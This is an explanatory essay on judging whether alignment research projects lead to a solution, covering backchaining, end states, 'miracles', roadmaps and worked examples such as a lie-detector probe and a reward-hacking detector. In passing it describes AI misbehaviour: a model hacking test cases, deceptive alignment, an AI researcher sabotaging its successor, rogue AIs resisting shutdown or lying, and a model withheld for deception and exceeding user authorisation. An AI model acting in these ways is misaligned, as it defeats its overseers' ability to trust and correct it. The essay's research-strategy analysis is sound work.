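# How to test whether an alignment research project is connected to a solution

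## What the test asks and why people proposed it

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes the inner structure of models, takes its statement of the alignment problem from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with must first make sure the purpose they give it is the one they "really desire".

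The alignment problem covers AI systems more capable than the people who build them, up to superintelligence, meaning one far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Developers can correct a weak system because they can check its answers. They could not check most of a superintelligence's answers, and they might get no chance to correct a mistake about its purpose.

Hardly any alignment researchers work directly on making superintelligence do what people intend. Day to day, they label transcripts, repair evaluation scripts or prove lemmas about idealised agents. Many steps separate this work from that goal, and researchers often leave most of them unstated. When they write in an introduction that a method "could help with alignment", the claim is too vague for a critic to dispute.

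The test involves writing those steps down and looking for the broken ones. It has no single inventor. It mainly uses backchaining, which means planning backwards from the goal and asking at each point what would have to be true just before. The alternative is forward-chaining, which means starting from a promising result, method or question and following where it leads. Researchers who prefer to work forwards can still occasionally test the direction they have taken.

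### The five steps

1. Name the end state, which is the situation in the world that the plan counts as success. "Better tools for inspecting models" is not an end state, since it leaves open what anyone does with the tools.
2. Write the path: the series of steps by which the project should contribute to the end state. Mark every load-bearing step, that is, every step whose failure breaks the path because no other step can replace it.
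3. Suppose that the project achieves everything it aims at, and ask what would still stand between us and the end state. This is the "what if we actually solved this" question.
4. Look for miracles. A miracle is a development that the plan needs and that its author's own picture of the world gives no reason to expect.
5. Place the work on a roadmap, a map of the results that the goal requires, which of them depend on which, and when people will need each.

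A written path is a kind of theory of change, which is an account of how an activity should produce its intended effect, with the assumptions stated. It is easy to confuse with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A path is about work someone wants to do rather than a system they want to run. Many paths include a step where developers need a safety case but do not yet know how to make one.

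### An invented example

A hypothetical team of four researchers is building a lie detector for language models. Their tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while producing an answer and flags assertions that the model internally represents as false. They train the probe on statements they already know to be true or false. It works fairly well on present models, and in their grant application they call it a step towards safe superintelligence.

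The team describes an end state in which developers run systems more capable than people, those systems pursue what the developers intend, and nobody runs one that does not. Just before that point, developers would need a sound safety case for each such system, and their rivals would have to hold themselves to the same standard. To make the safety case, developers would need to know whether the system deceives them and have a way to repair it if it does. They would check for deception with a lie detector that works on systems more capable than people, which the team hopes to build by extending its present probe. Most of these steps are necessary, but the lie detector may not be, since developers might learn about deception in some other way, for instance from staged tests.

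If the team succeeded completely, the probe would work on every system, even one whose developers had trained it against the probe. Developers could ask a system whether it would ever act against their wishes and believe the reply. That would be very valuable, but if the system truthfully answered "yes", they would still need a method for changing what it pursues. The probe also wouldn't make a rival any safer if that rival never installed it.

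The team may also find a miracle closer to its own work. The researchers label their training statements by checking the facts. Nobody can check the statements that matter most with a system more capable than people, so the path needs a probe that learns from easy statements and still works on those. If the team has found that probes trained on school arithmetic also work on research mathematics, this step is a bet with some support. If its experiments show accuracy falling as the statements get harder, and it has no idea why that would change, the path contains a miracle. One of the four may propose leaving the gap to automated alignment research, meaning alignment research done largely by AI systems. That would only add a step in which the developers have to trust those systems' work before they have a lie detector to check them with.

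On a roadmap, the carry-over result comes before the finished detector, which depends on it, and work on a repair method runs alongside. People will need both the detector and the repair method before they run the first systems whose work they cannot check. The roadmap makes one good experiment with hard statements look more pressing than another year spent improving accuracy on easy ones, so the project continues with a different next task.

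### Where the parts come from

People have long asked researchers to compare their daily work with what matters most in their field. In his talk *You And Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming (1986) recalled joining the chemists for lunch at Bell Laboratories and asking them what the important problems of their field were. After a week or so, he asked which important problems they were working on. Later he asked why they were at Bell Labs doing their work if it was not important and they did not think it would lead to anything important. After that, he had to find other people to eat with. In another telling, Hamming reduces these questions to why the chemists were not working on, and thinking about, the important problems in their area.

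One of the chemists, Dave McCall, told Hamming that autumn that he had thought about the remark all summer. He said he hadn't changed his research but thought the exercise was well worthwhile. McCall soon became head of his department and later joined the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming said he never heard the names of the others at the table again. This is thin evidence that the question improves research, because it rests on one man who said he continued the same work.

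Hamming's more useful point is that a problem is important only if someone has "a reasonable attack" on it. Physicists at Bell Labs did not work on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have brought them a Nobel Prize and any sum of money they wanted, because nobody had such an attack. A grand goal therefore does not justify a project unless there is a way to reach it from where the researchers are now. Hamming also judged scientists by their own beliefs. He complained that the average scientist spends almost all his time on problems that he himself expects neither to be important nor to lead to important ones. The definition of a miracle likewise uses the author's own picture of the world as the standard.

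Asking researchers to suppose that their project succeeds has a precedent in research funding. George Heilmeier, who ran the American defence research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for anyone proposing a research programme, and the agency still uses them. The fourth question in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* reads in part: "If you are successful, what difference will it make?" An applicant can answer that at length without mentioning what would still be missing. The "what if we actually solved this" question puts more emphasis on what would be missing.

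Some alignment researchers already write in a form that lets a reader ask about both. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists the ingredients that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs for its programme and states what would follow if they worked as hoped. One ingredient is "something to align to", a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are, even if it is slow and impractical to compute. If the ingredients worked, developers could in principle describe the algorithms inside a model as it trains. They could also flag deceptive alignment (a model that behaves well only as a means to some other end) and reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the intended task), and train against those flags. A critic can ask who will supply each item on such a list.

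The practice of writing out the path comes from the evaluation of social programmes. It is unclear who first used the phrase "theory of change", but the Center for Theory of Change's *TOC Origins* credits the evaluation researcher Carol Weiss with popularising it in 1995. She was writing about large community programmes against poverty, which were hard to evaluate partly because their designers had never spelled out how they were supposed to work. Her *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* proposed that evaluators identify all the assumptions behind a programme, in as much detail as possible, then gather data to see which ones fail and where.

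Weiss's example is job training for disadvantaged young people, which is meant to teach them skills and good working habits so that they find work. She split this process into fifteen "micro-steps". The young people have to hear about the training, sign up and keep coming. The trainers have to teach well. Jobs with adequate pay have to exist in the trades that the programme teaches, employers have to hire the trainees, and the trainees have to stay. Some of these steps lie outside the programme, since better teaching does not create vacancies. Weiss reported that even in the best cases such programmes raised employment among participants by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. A San Diego programme that policy circles hailed as a great success showed a gain of about 6 percent after two years, some of which had faded by the five-year follow-up.

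According to Weiss, people who run programmes may begin to notice "leaps of faith" when they write such chains out, and some of those she worked with valued the exercise as much as the evaluation. But researchers had completed only a few large evaluations of this kind, and she thought it too early for grand promises. Evaluators commonly used programme theory by 2007, when Rogers judged many of the uses simplistic in *Theory-Based Evaluation*. The Center for Theory of Change likewise complains that some developers use the term "theory of change" for a simple logframe, a chain that usually runs from inputs through activities and outputs to outcomes. Alignment researchers could make the same mistake. A path with a box for every stage and no assumptions between the boxes would look finished and be very hard to criticise.

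The word "miracle" entered the discussion of alignment strategy through an online chat that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), held with mostly anonymous guests in early September 2021. MIRI published the transcript that November. A guest asked how he would reassign researchers if he were dictator. Yudkowsky, who thought that most of the field was avoiding the hard problems, replied that he did not know and saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for "a miracle that violates some aspect of my background model" and prepare for one. Later in the chat he also called this a "positive model violation".

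A background model here is the set of beliefs a person uses to predict how AI, research and politics will go. A miracle is a welcome development that shows that part of this model is wrong. For example, someone who catches an hourly bus after two minutes is only lucky, but someone who sees a bus on a line he thought had closed last year has to revise his beliefs. Yudkowsky did not use "miracle" to mean an event of negligible probability, although readers have argued over his choice of word.

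Under this definition, the same step can be a miracle for one person and an ordinary expectation for another. Yudkowsky believed that aligning a sufficiently powerful system was too hard to do in the months or couple of years before a competitor built an unaligned one, so for him any plan that relied on doing it relied on a miracle. A researcher who has reasons to think the problem is easier can include the same step in her path without contradicting herself. Yudkowsky also wanted to prepare for miracles by having sizeable, closed machine-learning projects staffed by trustworthy people, because any world that received a miracle would plausibly need such projects to use it. This kind of preparation is consistent with the test as long as the planner's path doesn't count on the miracle happening.

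His remark about endgames comes from the same chat. A guest asked whether it was hopeless to spread public fear of AI research so that every project became harder. Yudkowsky asked what the resulting delay, perhaps three months or two years, would achieve if everyone died at the end of it. A guest answered that lack of public support had surely slowed the genetic manipulation of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky said he did not want to dismiss the whole strategy, but he expected the public's reaction to go in directions that nobody had chosen. He also complained that the strategy had no "visualized victorious endgame", which made it hard to work out the details. A technical research project can also lack a clear picture of how it would succeed.

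### Connection, likelihood and best use

When the guest brought up genetics and Yudkowsky brought up his endgame, they were partly answering different questions. One question is whether the campaign is likely to achieve its own aim of slowing AI research through public fear. Another is whether slower research is connected to a good end state, which depends on what somebody does with the extra time. A donor with a fixed budget would also want to know whether the campaign is the best use of the money. People arguing about alignment projects easily slip from one of these questions to another.

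A little arithmetic helps to keep connection and likelihood apart. Suppose that a path has *n* steps, and let *p*₁ be the probability that the first step holds, *p*₂ the probability that the next one holds given the first, and so on. The probability that the whole path holds is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

A project is connected to the end state if someone can write such a chain with no step missing and no miracle in it. The size of the product is a separate matter. With fifteen steps, as many as Weiss listed for job training, and a probability of 0.9 for each, the product is about 0.21. Every step is then a good bet, and the path as a whole still fails about four times in five. (The true figure is higher where a failed step has a substitute, which is one reason to mark the load-bearing steps.)

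A project can also be almost certain to succeed without being connected to a solution. The lie-detector team could very probably raise the detector's accuracy from 94 to 96 percent on statements that anyone can look up, and publish the result. If accuracy on such statements was never the obstacle, this improvement would bring a solution no closer.

Judging whether a project is the best use of effort means comparing it with other projects, which depends on facts that no single path includes: what resources the work takes, who else is doing it, and what the same people could do instead. The lie detector might be well connected and have decent odds, but still be a poor choice for a fifth researcher if thirty other teams were building one.

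Going through the five steps directly shows only whether a project is connected to a solution. It also helps with the other two judgements, since anyone estimating the odds will want the list of steps the plan depends on, and a roadmap can show which results nobody is working on. The steps don't provide the probabilities or the costs. Heilmeier's questions cover more. DARPA asks what difference success would make, what the risks are, how much the work will cost, how long it will take, and what mid-term and final "exams" would show whether it is succeeding.

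## Step one: say what would count as a solution

To tell whether the path from a project to a solution has a missing step, you need to know what would count as a solution. Suppose a method makes an AI system reliably safe but leaves it half as capable as its rivals. If governments had agreed to hold AI development back, people could use that system and lose little. If it had to compete with unsafe systems, hardly anyone would choose it, so the method would achieve almost nothing however well it worked. Two people who agree on every fact about the method can therefore disagree about whether it "helps with alignment" because they have different solutions in mind.

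In 2019 the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that AI safety researchers often use similar phrases to describe different long-term goals. He collected five "success stories", meaning scenarios in which a line of research contributes to a good outcome, and compared what each requires.

| Success story | What happens | Lead needed over rivals | Can safety cost some capability? | Needs strong global coordination? |
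|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | An autonomous superintelligence takes over the world and runs it according to human values | High | Yes | No |
| Pivotal Tool | An AI performs one limited but decisive act, then waits for instructions | High | Yes | No |
| Corrigible Contender | AIs that follow their users' wishes compete with one another and with any unaligned AIs | None | No | No |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | World powers hold AI back while researchers work on safety, and people use limited AIs in the meantime | None | Yes | Yes |
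| Research Assistant | A leading project builds AIs to help with its research and so extends its lead | Low | To some extent | No |

By these ratings, the method that halves capability could help the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver but would be useless for the Corrigible Contender. The ratings are one person's judgement, and readers disputed some of them. One objected that research was so early that most technical work could contribute to most of the stories. Another replied that a lot of research was already geared towards particular stories. For example, work on safe oracles (AIs that only answer questions) seemed to be aimed mainly at the Pivotal Tool.

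The discussion also revealed a gap in the Pivotal Tool story. If the tool's owners used it to shut down every rival project, they would then hold an extremely powerful AI that takes commands, in a world their own action had destabilised, and many governments would want it. The plan is therefore incomplete unless it also covers what happens after the decisive act.

The value of policy work also depends on the intended end state. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compared nine views of how the world could get through the arrival of powerful AI. Better cybersecurity at AI developers looked desirable under almost all of them. A larger American lead over China looked less valuable under those based on preserving an international balance of power, so someone campaigning for a larger lead needs to say which view they hold.

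### Carlsmith's definition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opened his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* by defining a solution. He starts from two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control" scenario, in which AIs that have gone rogue hold most of the power in the world and people have lost theirs or died. An AI goes rogue when it seeks power in a way that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or lying about its motives. The benefits goal is to gain access to the main good things superintelligence could do. This goal is met even if people could cure cancer with their AI and choose not to.

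In Carlsmith's terms, people fail on the alignment problem if they fail on Safety. They solve it if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent AI agents, and become able to safely draw out those agents' main useful abilities.

There are other ways not to fail. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, which is what everyone is doing now. They *handle* it if they build such agents and keep control, but can safely use them only for limited purposes such as mathematical research. Either way, they might still get the main benefits, for example from narrower AI systems or enhanced human minds. Carlsmith calls Safety with Benefits "victory" and Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure", and he would accept the latter if necessary.

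Given these distinctions, a project may help with one goal but not another. Research on emulating human brains in software contributes little to solving the problem in Carlsmith's sense, but it could be a main step towards avoiding the problem while keeping the benefits. A team that learns to confine a superintelligence to a sealed computer where it does only mathematics has helped people handle the problem, but may not have brought them closer to solving it.

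Carlsmith's standard is lower than the word "solve" suggests. He doesn't require that people can safely build the most powerful AIs possible, or that careful developers can keep pace with extremely incautious ones. He also doesn't require that the AIs fully share the values people would endorse after long reflection, or that control lasts forever, or even through the first few decades. One developer could therefore solve the problem in his sense while a rogue AI was already loose somewhere else. The lie-detector team chose a harder goal, a world in which nobody runs an unaligned system. Under Carlsmith's definition, the team could solve the problem without dealing with a rival who never installs the probe, though that rival would be just as dangerous.

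He writes that solving the problem in his sense is "very much not enough" to prevent a later loss of control. He keeps the standard low because whoever met it would have safe, superintelligent help with harder problems, including the design of the next generation of AIs. That is a sensible limit for a series of essays on the technical problem, but anyone using the definition to test a project should extend it to cover at least the first few decades. Otherwise the path will end while the danger remains.

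The definition deliberately leaves out some bad outcomes. For example, a dictator who uses an obedient AI to conquer a neighbouring country has not lost control of the AI. Delaney and colleagues count AI-enabled concentration of power among the three risks that their strategic visions should address, along with AI takeover and war. A project to stop a small group from seizing power with AI has no obvious place on a path to Carlsmith's solution, but it would be central to some of their visions.

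### Problem profile, competence and waystations

Some of what decides the outcome is beyond anyone's control. Carlsmith calls it the problem profile: the technical facts that make alignment easy or hard, such as which kinds of training produce AIs that scheme, or how much ability an AI loses if it has to reason in a form that people can read. Against this he sets civilisation's competence profile, the range of problem profiles on which it would reach victory or costly non-failure. The chance of not failing is then

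P(no failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(no failure given that profile),

where the sum runs over all the problem profiles that people might face.

In his model, competence consists mainly of three things. Safety progress extends the range of AI systems that developers can build safely. Developers use risk evaluation to find the limit of that range and how close they are to it. Capability restraint keeps them from crossing it. Broader features of a good civilisation, such as sound institutions and honest public debate, help with all three.

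People who dispute whether alignment is nearly solved often disagree about the problem profile. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Others in the article agree that present models have turned out better than they feared, but say that the hardest problem, overseeing systems smarter than people, is untouched. All of them could accept the same end state. Writing the end state and the guess about difficulty on separate lines helps, because a researcher who changes her mind about the difficulty should not have to change what she counts as success.

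Carlsmith advises against demanding safety on every possible problem profile, since a developer who insists on provably safe AI may neglect less ambitious measures that would help. He objects equally to approaches that imply "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die".

He places waystations between the present and the end state. These are milestones that can serve as the main goal of current planning. His examples include a global pause on frontier AI development, a large advance in transparency (the ability to see what is going on inside an AI system), AI systems that do alignment research, enhanced human minds, formal proofs of safety properties, and a standoff in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. As he understands it, MIRI's leadership favours a global pause followed by enhanced human minds, which would then work out alignment.

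Someone who reaches a waystation still has to get from there to the end state. Carlsmith says that a good waystation "makes it clear why the path becomes much easier from there". If the waystation is better transparency, that means saying who will look inside the system and how they can act on what they find. If it is a pause, that means saying what people will do with the time.

Whether a pause is an end state depends on how long it lasts. *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, by the AI risk research group Convergence Analysis, uses "endgame" to mean a state in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. The group wants the expected time to failure to be several hundred or several thousand years. An indefinite moratorium would qualify if it held, but a ten-year pause would only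 be an intermediate step.

### Leike's two routes

Carlsmith would accept one superintelligence that helps people safely as a solution. Jan Leike, who now leads a team at Anthropic, wrote *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022) while working on alignment at OpenAI. He asks how people could ensure that all future AI systems are aligned, and sees two ways to do it.

One route is to keep alignment research ahead of AI capabilities, so that the most capable systems are always aligned well enough never to overpower people. This requires either slowing capabilities research, which Leike expects to be prohibitively difficult, or devoting enough computing power to automated alignment research to have techniques ready for each new generation of systems.

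On the other route, researchers find a once-and-for-all solution that works for systems of any capability, and then everyone has to adopt it. Leike sketches four parts:

1. A formal theory of alignment, precise enough that "this system is aligned with this person" is a mathematical statement, either true or false.
2. A process for finding out what people value, which gives every human equal power over the result and which no technology company or single country runs.
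3. Training techniques that make a system fully aligned.
4. Tools for proving that a particular cutting-edge system satisfies the theory.

He wrote that his own team worked mainly on training techniques and aimed for a much lower standard than full alignment. The proofs looked especially remote, because just stating the theorem for a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion learned parameters, would take at least 175 gigabytes, and the best methods of the time could verify only limited properties of small image classifiers.

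The once-and-for-all solution depends on the work of a mathematician working on the formal theory, but her results might never matter on the perpetual route. The reverse is true of an engineer who finds a more efficient way to test next year's models. Leike expects people to keep working on the perpetual route until they discover a lasting solution, so the engineer may also be giving the mathematician more time. He adds that nobody knows whether either route is possible.

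On the perpetual route, risk accumulates. If each new generation of AI carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero with more generations. Convergence Analysis makes the same argument against treating existential risk as something to manage forever. But the total risk can stay low if the risk per generation shrinks fast enough. If it starts at 5 percent and halves with each generation, the total stays just under 10 percent, however many generations follow. Anyone who picks this route as an end state should therefore explain why later generations would be safer than earlier ones.

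In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike set the nearer goal of building a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and that the team trusts to do this research more than it trusts itself. Humans would then no longer have to align superintelligence directly.

### One tool and three end states

Reward hacking is one example. Leike recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, "loves hacking test cases", meaning it would get its code past the tests without solving the problem. Suppose a team builds a detector that reads the record of a model's work and flags this kind of cheating as reliably as a skilled engineer with unlimited patience. Like the engineer, the detector would fail on work that no human can follow.

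The first end state is permanently aligned superintelligence, which is Leike's once-and-for-all solution. The detector is barely connected to it, because identifying cheating requires knowing what the task was meant to achieve. An engineer knows that for a sorting program. But if a superintelligence proposes a new system of world trade, judging whether it has met the intention or only the wording requires the formal theory and the process for finding out what people value, and the detector supplies neither. It also misses a system that behaves perfectly in training because it expects to gain more by waiting. The detector might keep present models honest enough to help researchers build the missing parts, but that would make it a step towards a handover first.

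If the end state is safely handing alignment research over to AIs, the detector is much more closely connected to the solution. For areas of alignment research where progress is hard to measure, Leike suggests writing a scoring rubric, training models against it and refining it until they find it hard to hack. The detector catches models hacking the rubric while humans can still read the work. It may not be necessary, since staff could read samples themselves, but Leike says Claude already does most of the transcript reading on his team.

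The detector would still leave large parts of this path open. An AI researcher could do honest work on every scored task and sabotage the one that shapes its successor. It could also be sincere but have poor judgement, and the detector wouldn't catch bad philosophy because it isn't cheating. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author of the plan said that people should in practice mostly hand over to the AIs at a late stage, but agreed that making them philosophically competent might be very difficult and might not happen by default.

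Now suppose the team wants to give governments more time. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan for the American and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the project's view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. According to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the deal would depend on each side being able to verify what the other is doing. About 99 percent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and the plan needs devices that check what those centres are used for, which a reward-hacking detector does not do.

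The detector could contribute indirectly. If outsiders ran it on several companies' models and published how often each one cheated, officials might conclude that developers do not control their systems. This would require independent testers, published results and a receptive government, and a simple count that anyone can reproduce would help more than another gain in accuracy. The detector could also work against the delay, because a coding model that doesn't cheat is a better product and brings in money to develop the next one.

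So a team that wants a handover should make the detector work on research tasks, and one that wants to buy time should give it to outside inspectors. A team that wants to align superintelligence permanently should probably work on something else.

### If nobody knows what a solution looks like

A researcher may object that nobody knows what would count as a solution. Leike describes his sketch of a lasting solution as largely questions. Defining success in advance could also misdirect research. An alchemist would have defined it as making gold, which would have been a poor goal for planning work in chemistry.

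The objection is a good reason not to rely entirely on one description, but a researcher can hold several provisional end states at once. Convergence Analysis expects a robust plan to consist of conditionals, each giving the endgame and strategy to pursue in a particular scenario. Its *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends evaluating strategies across several plausible futures for the same reason. *AI governance to avoid extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, describes four scenarios, including a coordinated global halt and an American national project that leads to American dominance. A government research budget designed for the halt would be a poor fit for the national project.

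When no end state is clearly best, Convergence Analysis suggests preferring work that supports several, such as strengthening the organisations that work on AI governance. If little such work exists, it may be better to commit fully to one end state or a few compatible ones. The group also rules out "getting lucky" (for example, an unforeseen technical barrier that halts AI indefinitely) as a strategy, because it doesn't guide action.

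Even a provisional end state is useful for comparison. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander recalls that Kokotajlo published the plan partly to set a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining programme, voters can ask whether he has an end state in mind and whether it is as good as Plan A.

Considering several end states makes it easier to cheat. If there are enough of them, almost any project will fit one, and its author can pick the most flattering one after seeing the results. Writing the list before judging the project, and recording a verdict for each end state, removes most of the temptation.

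### A checklist for a usable end state

1. *People could observe it.* "AI systems are aligned" is a poor description, because, as Kokotajlo warns, a capable misaligned system might hide its failures until it no longer needs to. "Outside inspectors can examine and halt any training run above a stated size" is something people could check. Where the thing that matters is hidden, the description should name the evidence that will stand in for it and say how that evidence could mislead.

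2. *It is complete enough to expose missing parts.* Leike's four parts pass, although he cannot say how to build most of them, because a reader can see at once that a better training technique leaves three parts untouched. "Safe superintelligence" fails, because it does not mention other developers, or the years after the first system arrives.

3. *It is open about what it assumes of governments and companies.* An essay from OpenAI promises that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". A plan that relies on this promise should say who decides when the need has arisen, and what happens if a competitor carries on. One reader of *AI 2040* complained that the plan assumes, without listing it as an assumption, that by 2028 political leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence bound up with relations with China. The same reader asked why the government doesn't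 simply take over the AI companies in any of its scenarios. The authors themselves give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. With the political assumptions written out, a reader could see which of them keep that figure low.

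## Step two: write the path from the solution back to the project

A researcher who has chosen an end state writes it at the top of a page and asks what would have to be true just before it came about. She asks the same about each answer until she reaches work that somebody could begin this month with the tools they already have.

It helps to write each entry as a full sentence that says who does what and could turn out to be false. Hardly anyone would dispute "interpretability improves", but a critic could doubt several parts of "Staff at the largest developers check each new model's internals for signs of deception, and delay the release if they find any". *Nailing the basics*, a guide to theories of change, lists a clear actor and a stated level of confidence for each step among the features of an excellent theory.

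Below each entry, she marks whether all the conditions have to hold (AND) or any one of them would be enough (OR). The lie-detector team's conditions for a safety case come out like this:

*safety case* requires (*probe works* OR *staged tests work*) AND *repair method works*

To find the necessary steps, she imagines each condition failing in turn and asks whether the entry above it could still come true. Here the repair method is necessary and the probe is not. People tend to use OR too readily, though. The probe and the staged tests are both useless if the developer ignores the result, so they are not fully separate chances of success. She therefore has to add "the developer acts on the result" as a further AND condition.

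Working backwards produces necessary conditions, but together they may not be sufficient. So she should also read the finished page forwards and ask, for each entry, whether everything below it could hold while the entry still failed. For example, developers might be able to detect deception and have a way to repair it, but the repair might take two years when the next release is due in a month. The list would then need another entry about whether the repair can be done in time.

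### A path for a biorisk evaluation team

In 2026 an AI safety researcher published a worked path for someone who tests whether a company's models increase biological risks. The company has the invented name OpenBrain. Starting from the end state, the path runs roughly as follows:

1. The aim is to lower the chance that humanity wipes itself out with superintelligence. People can build it safely, or they can avoid building it unsafely. Evaluations provide information about a system without making it any safer, so they can only help with the latter.
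2. To avoid building it unsafely, somebody has to make a critical decision, either about regulation or about training or deploying a system that evaluations have flagged.
3. OpenBrain is more likely to listen to its own evaluators than to outsiders, so the researcher should work there.
4. Biological risk worries OpenBrain enough that bad results might lead it to withhold a model or slow down.
5. The evaluation on the researcher's desk tells OpenBrain something important about that risk.

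The path depends mostly on OpenBrain's willingness to act. The path's author calls this the biggest assumption and says that anyone who rejects it should see far less value in the job. More accurate tests would help little if the company's leaders had already decided to release the model.

*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, provides some recent evidence about this step. It discusses OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to go beyond what users had authorised. So a company will sometimes hold back a model because of what its own staff find. But these tests were about alignment rather than biology, and OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal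 course of business. This evidence is weaker than the path requires, since withholding one product is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

Drawing the same path as a tree, with a few conditions added, brings out two more problems:

- Nobody builds an unsafe superintelligence. This requires **all** of:
  - Somebody finds out in time that OpenBrain's system is dangerous, through **any** of:
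    - OpenBrain's own evaluators
    - outside testers
    - a smaller accident that reveals the danger
  - OpenBrain stops building the system, because **either**:
    - its leaders decide to stop, or
    - a government makes them
  - OpenBrain's rivals stop as well, for either of the same reasons.

OpenBrain could respond to a bad biology result by adding a filter that refuses dangerous questions and keep building. This might deal with the risk of a biological attack but do nothing about superintelligence. Even if OpenBrain paused, its rivals could continue. A researcher who doubts that the leaders would ever stop might therefore design the same evaluation to convince a government, which could restrain every company at once.

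The author suggests redoing only the last two steps for each new evaluation and revisiting the earlier ones less often.

A path this specific is a poor forecast. The decisive warning may come from a different company, or concern hacking rather than biology. Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, though it often makes people think it is, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

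The story still helps check whether any route exists. If many routes led from an evaluation to a good outcome, someone who knows the work well should be able to describe one in detail. If she tries honestly and can't, that is a bad sign for the project. Writing one is weaker evidence in its favor, because fluent writers can connect almost any activity to almost any result. For the check to work, she has to be willing to conclude that the project does not help.

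### Question marks and cruxes

In a talk to a Stanford student group in January 2020, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris recalled the argument that had persuaded him as a teenager: powerful AI would change the world, nobody knew how to align it, and almost any goals it might have would lead it to kill everyone, so some people should work on alignment. He still found this suggestive, but he said nobody would want to build a car on such an argument. Its gaps were also hard to see. For instance, it left out that alignment would hardly matter now if AI were 500 years away and people were going to run scanned human brains on computers in 20.

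His advice was to write end-to-end stories and to put explicit question marks wherever an answer is missing. Someone who believes a step only because clever people seem to believe it should write that down too. In this spirit he set out five cruxes, meaning beliefs that his decision to work on AI safety depended on:

- AI that can do all the intellectual work people do would be a big deal if it arrived in a world much like the present one.
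- It could plausibly arrive within fifty years, and before some other upheaval that would matter more.
- People can do good by thinking about it in advance.
- Developers will put good alignment solutions to use.
- His own research is of the useful kind.

Only the last of these concerns the quality of his research. Even excellent research would achieve little if developers never used alignment solutions.

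Shlegeris also looked for flaws in his own cruxes. He said that human-level AI would be a big deal only if it was cheap enough. At $500,000 per hour of work it would change very little, at $100 life would get "pretty interesting", and at $10 it would be really wild. He did not think a permanently high price was likely. He noticed this condition because he had written the belief as a separate line and asked how it could be false.

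He defined a "big deal" as something that makes it silly to have concrete plans for the time after it. This makes backchaining difficult because many end states lie well beyond the arrival of such AI. A researcher will often need to put question marks next to the entries near the top of the page, and she should be suspicious if her account of the years after superintelligence is as detailed as her account of next spring.

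### Starting from a story of failure

Some researchers find it easier to say how things would go wrong than how they would go right. Mark Xu proposed starting with the failure. He imagined someone near a bomb that is about to explode. Backchaining from "nobody gets hurt" could suggest defusing the bomb, which requires learning about bombs, but there is no time to take a class. It is more useful to ask why the explosion would hurt anyone. A timer closes a circuit, the explosive throws out bits of metal, and people are standing nearby with nothing in between. The person could move them away or put up a wall.

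Xu applied this to an argument by Richard Ngo that advanced AI would be dangerous. He did not pursue the claim that people will build such AI, because the economic incentives looked too strong. He was less sure that the resulting systems would pursue large-scale, long-term goals, and asked what in training produces goals and how to keep them from growing in scope. He also asked whether some simple goal might be safe. One candidate was "win this debate", the goal in Debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other. That goal could be compatible with what people want and might not grow into something larger. He ended up with six research questions.

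The AND/OR marks explain why this is attractive. A story of disaster is a chain in which every link has to hold, so breaking any one link stops it:

not (*A* AND *B* AND *C*) = (not *A*) OR (not *B*) OR (not *C*)

There may be many such stories, and safety requires stopping them all. Xu compares blocking some of them to checking the first ten lines of a thousand-line program and finding no bug, which makes the program only slightly more trustworthy. He concludes that blocking failures is most useful to people who expect AI to go fairly well by default, because for them it resembles looking for faults in an aircraft design. He thinks people who expect disaster by default would do better to plan backwards from success.

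The story also has to describe the real cause of the danger. Someone who fears that an AI has a will separate from its code, and will use it to rewrite that code, might spend years on safeguards against self-modification. If the fear was mistaken, the safeguards would not reduce the real danger.

### A programme built wholly by backchaining

Orthogonal, an alignment research organisation founded in 2023, planned backward from a solution. In *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, Carado (2023) calls backchaining a core part of the organisation's approach. This means finding an "at least remotely plausible" story of how people avoid disaster, then working out how to get there. The story has two main parts, both necessary. Researchers write, entirely in mathematics, a goal that would lead to good worlds if an AI pursued it, and they design an AI that takes such a goal and pursues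 it.

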